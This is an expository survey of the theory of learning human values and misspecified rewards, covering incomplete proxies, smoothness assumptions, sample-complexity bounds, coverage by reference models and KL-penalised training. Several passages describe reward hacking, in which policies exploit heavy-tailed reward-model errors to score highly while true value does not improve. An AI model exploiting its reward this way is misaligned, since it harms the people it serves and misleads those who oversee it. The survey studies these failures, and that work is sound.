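Haug and colleagues' bound is finite because every plan's feature totals are finite. Without such limits, omitting a feature can do far more harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and limited resources that force trade-offs between them. The person gives a system a proxy, a reward that counts only some of the attributes, and the system increases it as far as possible. If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could still trade a little of it for more of an attribute that the proxy counts.

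How much this matters depends on how low the attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the service maximises only the sum of the first two, and no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero. The total falls to 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss.

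Value can fall below any given level only if an omitted attribute can drop low enough. The other condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every incomplete proxy is dangerous exactly when this condition holds. It holds, for example, when value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, increasing any attribute always uses resources, and the benefit of an extra unit, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

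Suppose Maria's pay and health are scored so that their sum cannot exceed zero, and her harm is 2^(−pay) + 2^(−health). With both at zero, the harm is 2. If a system that counts only pay moves ten points from health to pay, the harm rises to about 1,024, and after 20 points it exceeds a million. If her value were pay plus health, the same transfers would leave her no worse off.

In Abbeel and Ng's setting, each feature lies between 0 and 1, so omitting one can reduce the reward at each step by no more than its weight. A loss within this limit could still be severe, because the lowest value on the scale may represent death.

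One remedy is for the system to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But someone has to identify what must not change, which is nearly as hard as listing what matters. Another remedy is for Maria to keep revising the proxy, so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, this leads to steady improvement until too many attributes matter equally. If the system might waste resources, the only way to guarantee that she loses nothing is to switch it off immediately.

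Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into attributes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies impractically many bits of information about the true reward. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe because doing great harm takes skill.

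Those conditions can't hold for someone whose values are a weighted sum of a modest number of known features. With 1,000 features and 16 bits for each weight, 16,000 bits would convey her whole reward function. Marklund and colleagues start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. They therefore disagree with defenders of linear rewards mainly about whether anyone could supply the list of features.

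## The assumption that similar outcomes have similar value

A designer who can measure jobs but doesn't know how the measurements combine into value can assume that similar jobs have similar value. Suppose each job has d measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the distance between two jobs is the largest difference in any one measurement.

Maria's reward function is continuous if a small enough change to a job changes its value by as little as we like. This doesn't say how small is small enough, so the reward could still plunge and recover between two jobs that look almost identical. A Lipschitz condition excludes this by limiting the slope:

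|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y),

where L is a constant that the designer has to choose. A Hölder condition replaces the distance with the distance to the power β. For β above 1, it instead limits how fast the slopes can change, so a higher β means a smoother reward. Weighted sums of the measurements are a special case, smooth at every β.

### Covering the space of outcomes

Suppose L is 1 and Maria rates one job at 0.7. Every job within 0.1 of that job must then be worth between 0.6 and 0.8 to her. To know the value of all jobs to within 0.1, the assistant needs a rated job within 0.1 of each. It can divide the range of every measurement into five equal parts, creating 5^d cells, and ask Maria to rate the job at the centre of each cell. That takes 25 ratings for two measurements, about 390,000 for eight and about 10^14 for 20. At one rating a second, the 20-measurement case would take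 Maria three million years.

No method avoids this growth. The centres are at least 0.2 apart, so her ratings could be 0.6 at some of them and 0.4 at the others, in any pattern, without breaking the Lipschitz condition. An assistant that skips a cell therefore can't tell whether the rating at its centre is 0.6 or 0.4. The fat-shattering dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of points at which the class allows every pattern of values above and below some reference level by at least a given margin. It is the counterpart for numerical predictions of the VC dimension for yes-or-no answers. For Lipschitz rewards it is finite at every margin, so a guarantee exists, but the dimension grows exponentially with d.

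This guarantee concerns how much jobs are worth, not which of two jobs Maria prefers, so a learner can get all the values nearly right and still misjudge many near-ties. If she only compares jobs and never makes a mistake, smoothness doesn't restrict her answers to any finite set of questions. This is because we can divide any reward function on those jobs by a large enough number to satisfy any Lipschitz condition without changing the ranking.

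Noisy ratings add a second source of error. With n ratings and cells of width h, each cell contains about n × h^d ratings, and averaging them leaves a random error of about 1/√(n × h^d). Treating all jobs in a cell alike adds an error of up to about h^β. Wide cells reduce the random error and narrow cells reduce the other one. The two are equal when h is n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a total error of order

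n^(−β/(2β+d)).

This is the standard rate in nonparametric statistics, which estimates functions without assuming a formula for them, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For β above 1, the learner has to fit a curve in each cell instead of an average. Halving the error requires 2^(2+d/β) times as many ratings.

| Measurements | Cells needed for 0.1 | Extra data to halve the error, β = 1 | Extra data to halve the error, β = 4 |
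|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16 times | 6 times |
| 8 | about 390,000 | 1,024 times | 16 times |
| 20 | about 10^14 | 4.2 million times | 128 times |

For a weighted sum, the factor is 4 regardless of the number of measurements. Smoothness can therefore offset high dimension only if β grows with d, and a mild condition on the slope is far from enough.

### Purchases that jump

Economists met the same problem when studying consumer demand. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) explains that Beigman and Vohra's 2006 negative result holds because the utility functions of shoppers who prefer more of every good have infinite fat-shattering dimension.

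Suppose Maria buys only books and coffee, at fixed prices. With 100 euros she spends everything on books, with 101 everything on coffee, and with 102 everything on books again. These choices don't contradict one another, because she couldn't have afforded any of the later purchases earlier. Some utility function that rises with both goods therefore fits them all. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, this function can be concave, which means that extra units add less and less value. The same holds if her budget rises in steps of a cent, or a hundredth of a cent, however often she switches and in whatever pattern.

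Beigman and Vohra's remedy is an income-Lipschitz condition, which limits how much purchases can change for each extra euro of income. Switching from all books to all coffee then requires some minimum rise in income, so only a limited number of switches can occur within a given income range. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024) states the resulting theorem. For any source of prices, a number of purchases polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ is enough to predict demand with an average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner has to know the Lipschitz constant. This form of the theorem also leaves open how the number of purchases grows with the number of goods, so it doesn't solve the problem of dimension.

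Maria's unpredictability is less worrying for an assistant that acts on her behalf. She bought coffee when she had 101 euros. When she had 102, she could have bought the same coffee but bought books, so she values 102 euros' worth of books at least as much as that coffee. So if the assistant wrongly buys her 101 euros' worth of books, she loses at most the value of one more euro's worth of books.

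### What smoothness adds in the limit

For an experimenter's estimates to converge to a person's true preference, Chambers and colleagues require local strictness and a closed class of possible preferences. A class is closed if no sequence of preferences inside it converges to one outside it.

They illustrate the danger with Bob, who prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1. A rival hypothesis assigns the number 0 the top value of 1. The value then drops to 0 at some tiny number and climbs steadily back to 1 as the numbers increase. If no question involves the number 0, this hypothesis fits all of Bob's answers so far, provided the drop happens close enough to 0. The experimenter can keep moving the drop closer to 0 and never learn that Bob likes 0 least.

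A limit on slopes rules out such drops. In one of their applications, a person consumes a good at several dates, and each extra unit must add at least *a* and at most *b* to the value of immediate consumption. The upper limit is a Lipschitz condition. Together with a lower limit on the discount factors, the two bounds make the class of preferences closed and every preference in it locally strict. Monotonicity can have a similar effect. *Recovering utility* shows that for gambles over money, where a higher payoff in every state is always better, an experiment that recovers the preference also recovers the utility function in many standard models.

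Chambers and colleagues also give a rate of convergence for classes of preferences with finite VC dimension. Their estimate is the preference in the class that conflicts with the fewest of the person's answers. It works without knowing how often the person makes mistakes, as long as the person is always more likely to choose the better option. For any true preference in the class, the number of answers needed to come within a distance η of it with probability at least 1 − δ is of order ln(1/δ) / r(η)². Here r(η) is the smallest gap between how often the true preference agrees with the person's answers and how often a preference at least η away from it does.

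Even then, the upper bound on the number of answers needed can grow very quickly. For lotteries over three prizes, if the chance of choosing correctly rises in proportion to the difference in expected utility, the bound grows as 1/η^20, so halving η multiplies it by about a million. Predicting choices within the same class takes a modest number of answers, so recovering a preference may take many more answers than predicting choices from it, though the true number could be below the bound.

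### Smooth rewards for language models

Reward modeling for language models has to use people's judgments of one response to estimate the value of others, because each response usually appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public contest in which people compared 130 chatbots 1.7 million times. Each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons, so its score could be estimated on its own.

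They assume that an existing model turns every prompt and response into d numbers, that the reward is a Hölder function of these numbers, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons with an almost certain outcome must also be rare, to a degree measured by a number α between 0 and 1. They prove that a suitable neural network then predicts the probabilities of people's choices with an error that shrinks, logarithms aside, at least as fast as

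n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β+d)).

For α = 1 the exponent is −2β/(2β+d), which is the standard rate again, for squared error.

The theorem shows that the usual method converges, but too slowly to be useful for realistic values of d. If the model describes each response by 4,096 numbers and the reward is only Lipschitz, halving the error bound takes 2^2049 times as much data, a number with 617 digits. Reward models learn useful things from far less data, so smoothness alone can't explain why they work. People's rewards may depend on only a few directions among the 4,096, or the responses may occupy a small part of the space.

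Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound regret instead, and find that clear preferences greatly reduce the data needed to lower the bound. With β = 1 and d = 8, halving it takes about a billion times as much data if the best option may often be nearly tied with another. The factor falls toward 1,000 if the best option nearly always wins by a clear margin. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar reward, but the goals differ. Close comparisons reveal how large a difference in reward is, but a clear winner is easy to pick without knowing the difference exactly.

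### Similar by which measure?

Everything so far depends on how the distance is defined. If the distance between two jobs were the difference in their value to Maria, her reward would satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 and all jobs would lie along a single line, but a designer would need to know her values already to compute it. Choosing a distance therefore means guessing about her values, much like choosing the language in which to measure description length.

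Outcomes described in similar words can differ greatly in value. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few letters or words in 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. People gave an average rating of −2.94 to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", where negative numbers mean immoral. When "shame" became "shave", the rating rose to 0.48. Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in scored −2.36, but 1.22 when the neighbour was a mosquito. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, hardly changed, moving from −3.9 to −3.82 for the beard and from −3.47 to −3.28 for the lift. Newer models may well handle these changes better, but the human ratings show a more lasting problem, which is that changing a single letter in a description can greatly change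 the moral value of what it describes.

There may be no fixed distance that matches people's sense of similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the debate in psychology. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity can't be a distance, because people's judgments of it are asymmetric and change with context, whereas the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. Robert Nosofsky found in 1986 that distances can fit people's judgments very well if the weight on each dimension varies with the context. A value learner would then have to know which weights apply, since two jobs may be close when Maria is worried about rent and far apart when she is thinking about her children.

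### Borrowing people's sense of similarity

One way to get a distance between outcomes is to ask people how similar the outcomes are. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this helps in learning human values. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and popularity, with 20 people rating each quality.

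The learner was a simple statistical program that predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. Its measure of similarity came either from people or from one of 20 language models. For 1,000 turns, it chose from ten actions, drawn from half of the list, and saw a noisy version of the average human score for its choice. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

When the learner of morality used people's similarity judgments, it averaged 71 on the new actions and chose one that people had scored below 50 about 18 times in 1,000. When similarity depended only on the length of the description, it averaged 52 and made 438 such choices per 1,000. Among the language models, the learner tended to do better when a model's similarities were closer to people's, for every quality except difficulty. For morality, the correlation between this closeness and the learner's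 average score on new actions was 0.63. Difficulty may be an exception because how hard an action is depends on who performs it.

The effect on safety during learning was less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more humanlike similarities chose slightly more actions scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues report that these extra actions scored only just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer very bad actions.

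These results support the assumption that people give similar value to actions they consider similar. But people may have called two actions similar partly because they thought both were morally wrong, in which case the distance already included some of the value judgments it was used to predict. Measuring the distance also took 28,000 ratings of similarity, compared with about 10,000 ratings of the ten qualities. Collecting a distance is only worthwhile if it can be reused for many values and many people. The experiment suggests that one distance can be reused for many values, but because the experiment averaged over raters, it doesn't show that the same distance would suit Maria.

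Similarity may also help predict how training an AI system on one value affects its other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that in language models, this effect depends partly on how similar the model's internal representations of the trained value and the other values are.

### Cliffs in what people value

Even with the right distance, value might not change smoothly. *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendent worth, and so refuse to compare with other goods or trade away. Psychologists also use the term "protected values", and call the forbidden exchanges "taboo trade-offs". If Maria would not work on weapons for any salary, her reward drops sharply between civilian and military engineering, though the daily work may hardly change.

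The evidence that such values are absolute is weaker than the language people use about them. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. The values they held sacred remained stable after six months. But a seven-point scale can't distinguish infinite worth from very great worth, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that studies like this one chose participants because they were extreme. Laboratories also usually can't carry out the outcomes in question, as *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) notes, so a participant who refuses a hypothetical million gives up nothing.

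A milder view, from *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, is that we can read a moral obligation as a minimum level of some value. Below that level, no gain elsewhere compensates for a loss, but above it people may freely trade that value for others. Maria might insist on a reasonably safe workplace but, above that minimum, accept slightly more risk for better pay.

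Lexical priority is more extreme. If safety has lexical priority over pay, Maria takes the safer of two jobs no matter how small the difference or how bad the pay, and considers pay only when the jobs are equally safe. Such a preference isn't even continuous, because it can reverse when a tiny difference in safety shrinks to zero.

Yet lexical priorities are easy to learn. If Maria ranks 20 known criteria by priority, and we know which direction is better for each, there are 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. By the bound for finite lists, about 910 answers to randomly chosen questions are enough with ε and δ at 5%, whereas covering the same 20 dimensions took 10^14 ratings. People whose values violate smoothness may still satisfy another assumption that makes those values learnable.

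The best evidence for gradual trade-offs comes from a dilemma designed to make people refuse to trade. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. In one version, six million conscripted soldiers will die if the country bombs no civilians, and almost none will die if it kills four million civilians. Killing four civilians saves about six soldiers. Participants could also choose options in between, and they answered 21 versions with different numbers at stake. An influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene holds that people have an emotional alarm that rules out killing bystanders and can't be weighed against anything else. Guzmán and colleagues took this to predict that nobody would choose a compromise, but many people did.

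Greene has replied that the theory allows for compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answers that the theory can't explain compromises that, like these, obey the axioms of rational choice. Either way, many participants were willing to trade innocent lives against other lives at some rate. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that the usual yes-or-no dilemmas hide such fine-grained trade-offs, so some apparent jumps in value may come from the form of the question.

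But compromise doesn't imply smoothness. The participants' judgments satisfied an axiom that is a standard test of whether purchases are consistent with a utility function, and Maria's wild switches between books and coffee would satisfy it too. To test smoothness, an experimenter would have to change the numbers in small steps and check that the answers also change in small steps.

### Smooth in pieces

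Human values are plausibly smooth in most places, with a few sudden jumps. If the designer knows where the jumps are, they make little difference, because the assistant can treat each side as a separate problem. Luo and colleagues' theorem already has this form. It requires the value of each action to vary smoothly with the situation, but allows jumps between actions.

If the cliff's location is unknown, a guarantee can still hold for most jobs. A flat cliff at right angles to one of the measurements passes through only one cell in five when cells are 0.2 wide, and one in fifty when they are 0.02 wide. The assistant may be badly wrong in those cells but is nearly right elsewhere. The guarantee requires jobs to be spread fairly evenly, because if they were all near the cliff, every prediction would be unreliable. The cliffs must also have a fairly simple shape. If there can be any number of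 them, running anywhere, then every pattern of answers is possible and the coin-flip argument applies again.

An assistant that searches for the best job may favor the cells where it is unreliable. Suppose dustier work pays more, and dust hardly bothers Maria up to a limit of 0.63 but ruins her lungs above it. The best job is then just below the limit. If the assistant knows only that 0.5 is fine and 0.7 is not, it can find the limit to within 0.01 by asking five more questions, each of which halves the gap. But if the limit also depends in an unknown way on seven other measurements, such as hours and ventilation, the assistant may have to repeat the search in each of 5^7 cells, which takes about 390,000 questions.

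Maria loses less if the assistant is cautious. If it never goes above 0.5, and L is 1 on the safe side, she loses at most 0.13 compared with the best job. Protected values may be even easier to handle, because people usually know they hold them. Maria can say in one sentence that she won't work on weapons, but she might discover the dust limit only by falling ill.

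## The assumption that an existing model is already close to right

Developers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a designer can take one as a reference model and assume that it is nearly right about Maria. This assumption has two versions. Coverage means that, with probability at least γ, the model gives an answer she would accept, even if most of its answers are bad. Closeness means that her ideal assistant would give the same answers as the model, with somewhat different frequencies. Closeness is the stronger assumption. If the ideal assistant's answers are always acceptable, and it gives none of them more than 20 times as often as the model does, then at least one in 20 of the model's answers is acceptable.

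### Choosing among drafts

Hanneke and colleagues work out what can be learned when the reference model has coverage. Suppose the model drafts application letters, which Maria would either accept or reject, and for almost every vacancy a draft is acceptable with probability at least γ. During training, the model writes k drafts for each of m vacancies, and Maria marks the acceptable ones. For a new vacancy, the model writes another k drafts, and the assistant must pick one without asking her. A class of reward functions is alignment learnable if, for any γ, ε and δ, finite values of k and m are enough to guarantee, in the PAC sense, that with probability at least 1 − δ the assistant picks an unacceptable draft for at most a fraction ε of new vacancies.

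The VC dimension is the wrong measure here because it counts every opinion Maria might have about any letter, while the assistant only has to tell a good letter from a bad one when both are available. Hanneke and colleagues replace it with the alignment dimension, which uses lists of pairs of letters, with both letters in a pair written for the same vacancy. The class shatters a list if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list the class shatters.

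Suppose Maria wants either only formal or only chatty letters for banks, and either only formal or only chatty letters for start-ups, with the two preferences independent. One pair contains a formal and a chatty letter for some bank, and a second pair contains the same for some start-up. All four combinations of winners are possible, so the class shatters this list. Any third pair would also be for a bank or a start-up, so its winner would follow from one of the first two, and the dimension is therefore 2. If her taste could vary from firm to firm without any pattern, the dimension would be infinite.

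Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite, which is true of some classes with infinite VC dimension. In the earlier example, Maria always accepts direct applications but has patternless opinions about agencies. The alignment dimension there is 0 because every reward function in the class accepts all direct applications.

The drafts can also provide information that the training data lack. Suppose we can rank letters by boldness, and for each vacancy Maria accepts every letter up to some limit, which varies without any pattern. Past vacancies don't help predict the limit for a new one, so a yes-or-no reward function fitted to them in advance can't identify which of two drafts goes too far. But if any of the drafts is acceptable, the mildest one is. The alignment dimension is again 0, and the assistant can send the mildest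 draft.

This caution doesn't always work, because sometimes no draft is acceptable under every reward function that still fits the data. A tournament works for every learnable class. The assistant takes pairs of training drafts in which Maria accepted exactly one, and learns a rule that picks the accepted draft. For a new vacancy, it applies the rule to every pair of drafts, gives each winner a point, and sends the draft with the most points.

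Suppose 5 of 53 drafts are acceptable. If the rule is right about every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable draft, each acceptable draft beats all 48 unacceptable ones. An unacceptable draft can beat at most the other 47, so the winner must be acceptable. This holds however the rule decides between two acceptable drafts or two unacceptable ones.

### How many drafts and how many labels

The chance that all k drafts are unacceptable is at most (1 − γ)^k, which is less than e^(−γk). This falls to ε or below when

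k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε).

For ε = 0.01, that means 47 drafts if γ = 0.1 and about 4,600 if γ = 0.001, which is tedious for a person but feasible for a computer. The full theorem requires 53 and about 5,300 drafts, respectively, because it reserves half of the permitted errors for mistakes in the tournament.

Labels are the larger requirement. With alignment dimension d, the theorem's number of training vacancies is of order (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)), ignoring further logarithms. The k² appears because k drafts form about k²/2 pairs, and the rule must be unlikely to fail on any of them. For 53 drafts, a dimension of 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.4 million vacancies, each with 53 labelled drafts. For γ = 0.001, the number of vacancies is 10,000 times as large. These numbers are sufficient but can be far higher than necessary. In the example of banks and start-ups, two answers from Maria would be enough.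 Hanneke and colleagues leave open how many labels are necessary in general.

Even with good coverage, the reward class must be restricted, because the assistant has to recognise acceptable drafts as well as have them available. Suppose the alignment dimension is infinite, so the class shatters lists of any length. Let a coin decide which letter in each pair Maria accepts, and let the reference model write both letters equally often. Half of its drafts are then acceptable, so coverage is excellent. But if the list is long enough, the drafts for a new vacancy will probably all come from pairs the assistant has never seen, and, as in the earlier coin-flip argument, whichever it picks is wrong half the time.

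The earlier assumptions can supply the missing restriction. A list of a million reward functions has alignment dimension at most 19, for the same reason that its VC dimension is at most 19. If Maria accepts a letter whenever a weighted sum of known features passes a threshold, the dimension is at most the number of features, because the accepted letter in a mixed pair has the higher sum.

The theorem also assumes realizability and binary rewards. Binary rewards can't rank one acceptable letter above another, so they suit tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems, better than they suit most human values. Hanneke and colleagues list graded preferences as an open problem. Training requires several labelled drafts per vacancy, whereas developers usually collect one comparison between two drafts.

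### Keeping good answers within reach

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average number of drafts, across prompts, that a model must write to produce one of the best possible answers. If the model needs 2 drafts for 99% of vacancies and 1,000 for the rest, the average is about 12. Someone who knew the true reward could then have the model write N drafts and pick the best. They would miss the optimum for at most 12/N of vacancies, so 1,200 drafts would keep failures below 1%. Hanneke and colleagues' condition is harder to meet, because coverage must hold for almost every vacancy and the worst ones determine γ.

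*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage of high-quality answers is both necessary and sufficient for further training or repeated sampling to succeed. It also argues that we can expect coverage because training a model to predict the next word implicitly favours it. Coverage carries over to new text faster than prediction accuracy does.

But further training can destroy it. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the original model needs at most six attempts on average. They then train it with REINFORCE, the algorithm that common training methods for language models build on. The average reward rises at every step, yet the best answer becomes exponentially rare. Roughly, the model shifts towards decent answers it already gives often, and it can't learn from answers it no longer gives. It eventually recovers, but this may take exponentially many steps.

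Penalising departures from the original model doesn't prevent this collapse, but repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest version of the model helps, because it makes each round a small, safe step. Over many rounds, the model can still end up far from the original. The resets let it reach the highest reward, which helps only if the reward is right.

### Reweighting the reference model

The usual way to train for closeness is to maximise the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than under the reference. A larger η means a weaker penalty. If π₀(a) is the probability that the reference model gives answer a, the best policy gives it with probability proportional to

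π₀(a) × e^(η r(a)).

Suppose the reference model writes formal letters 90% of the time and chatty ones 10% of the time, and Maria's reward is 1 for chatty letters and 0 for formal ones. The best policy writes chatty letters 23% of the time with η = 1 and 94% of the time with η = 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of any answer changes by at most a factor of e^η, which is about 2.7 when η = 1.

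Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show how much this helps a learner. In each round, the assistant writes one letter with its current policy and another with the reference model, and Maria picks the one she prefers. The assistant finds the reward function that best explains all her choices so far, and then acts as if it were correct. It adds no bonus for exploring and takes no precautions against uncertainty. If the true reward is on a finite list of N and Maria's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total regret over T rounds is at most of order

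e^η × D × log(NT/δ),

where D, the eluder dimension, measures how long new questions can keep revealing disagreements between reward functions that agreed on the earlier ones.

The regret grows only with the logarithm of T because the penalty makes the policy change gradually with the estimated reward. Near the optimum, a small error in the estimate therefore adds regret proportional to the square of the error. The squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t after t rounds, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T. Without the penalty, a tiny error can flip the assistant's choice completely, and total regret typically grows like √T. Increasing T from a thousand to a million multiplies √T by about 32 but only doubles ln T.

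The other reason is that the reference model's letters provide evidence about every policy that could turn out to be best, since each of those policies gives any letter a probability within a factor of e^η of the reference model's. In the earlier example, a single mistaken comparison led an assistant to recommend a start-up that was worse for Maria. With η = 1, that mistake could make the recommendation at most 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the assistant doesn't need pessimism to protect her.

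This protection depends on η being small. Wu and colleagues also give a bound for learning from comparisons collected in advance. With a million candidate reward functions, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and pairs of letters drawn from the reference model, the bound is about 200,000 comparisons for η = 1 and 3 billion for η = 5.

Wu and colleagues also define regret unusually, measuring it against the policy that scores best after the penalty is subtracted. With η = 1, an assistant that writes chatty letters only 23% of the time has zero regret, even though chatty letters are what Maria wants. The guarantee therefore applies to her values only if her ideal assistant is a mild reweighting of the reference model.

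### When the learned reward is wrong

Developers also use the penalty to protect against errors in the learned reward, hoping that a model kept near the reference can't exploit those errors. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out a gap in this protection. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the learned reward alone determines which becomes more likely, so the penalty doesn't correct a reward that ranks the worse output higher.

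The failure can be worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while their true value is no better than that model's.

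Suppose the chance that the learned reward overrates one of the reference model's letters by more than t is 1/t³. A new policy writes such overrated letters with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average score rises by more than 10. With t = 1,000, it writes one overrated letter in 100, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1 million, it writes one in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003. Maria gains nothing from the higher score, because nearly all the letters are the same as before. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t, and the penalty would work.

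Light tails aren't enough by themselves. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound. Independence is hard to justify. If the learned reward makes large errors only about mediocre letters, the highest-scoring letters are mediocre ones with large errors, and selecting for extreme scores gains nothing.

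The theorem shows that disastrous policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, on sequences the reference model was extremely unlikely to produce. Using the best of these sequences in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and almost no gain in reward. Both reward models were small by today's standards, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues conclude that something other than the KL penalty must explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

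Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and Wu and colleagues' theorem effectively imposes a cap by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. But a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give the system no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) change the penalty instead, using Rényi divergences, which give large increases in probability more weight than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. For the two policies with overrated letters, the order-2 divergence is about 11.5 and 18.4, so it rises as the letters become more extreme, while KL falls towards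 zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise, if its tails shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential of some power of t, even a power below 1. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did. But limiting the rise in the learned reward doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises.

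### A reward that is right on average

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker assumption about the learned reward. They suppose only that it has a correlation ρ above zero with the true reward in the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. In rare cases, the two may differ by any amount. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)),

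where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average probability ratio minus 1.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of learned reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so Maria may end up worse off. The bound can show that an improvement is real, but it doesn't guarantee that one is possible. The designer must also know ρ, and estimating it requires some access to the true reward.

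In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to dose insulin in a simulator of diabetes patients, with a learned reward that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy at every dose by giving slightly less each time, and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation as well as changes in how it acts there. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better.

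| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | same as on actions |

For insulin, penalising actions alone prevented disaster but brought no improvement, while the χ² penalty on situations and actions came close to the −43.4 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and χ² did only slightly better than KL. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model, so that column doesn't measure what people would have thought of the answers.

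### How well models predict people

The assumption is plausible only if existing models already contain a good deal of information about what people choose. The broadest evidence comes from Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on data from 160 psychological experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its training data, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The added parameters amount to only 0.15% of the original model's, which suggests that the original model already contained much of the necessary knowledge.

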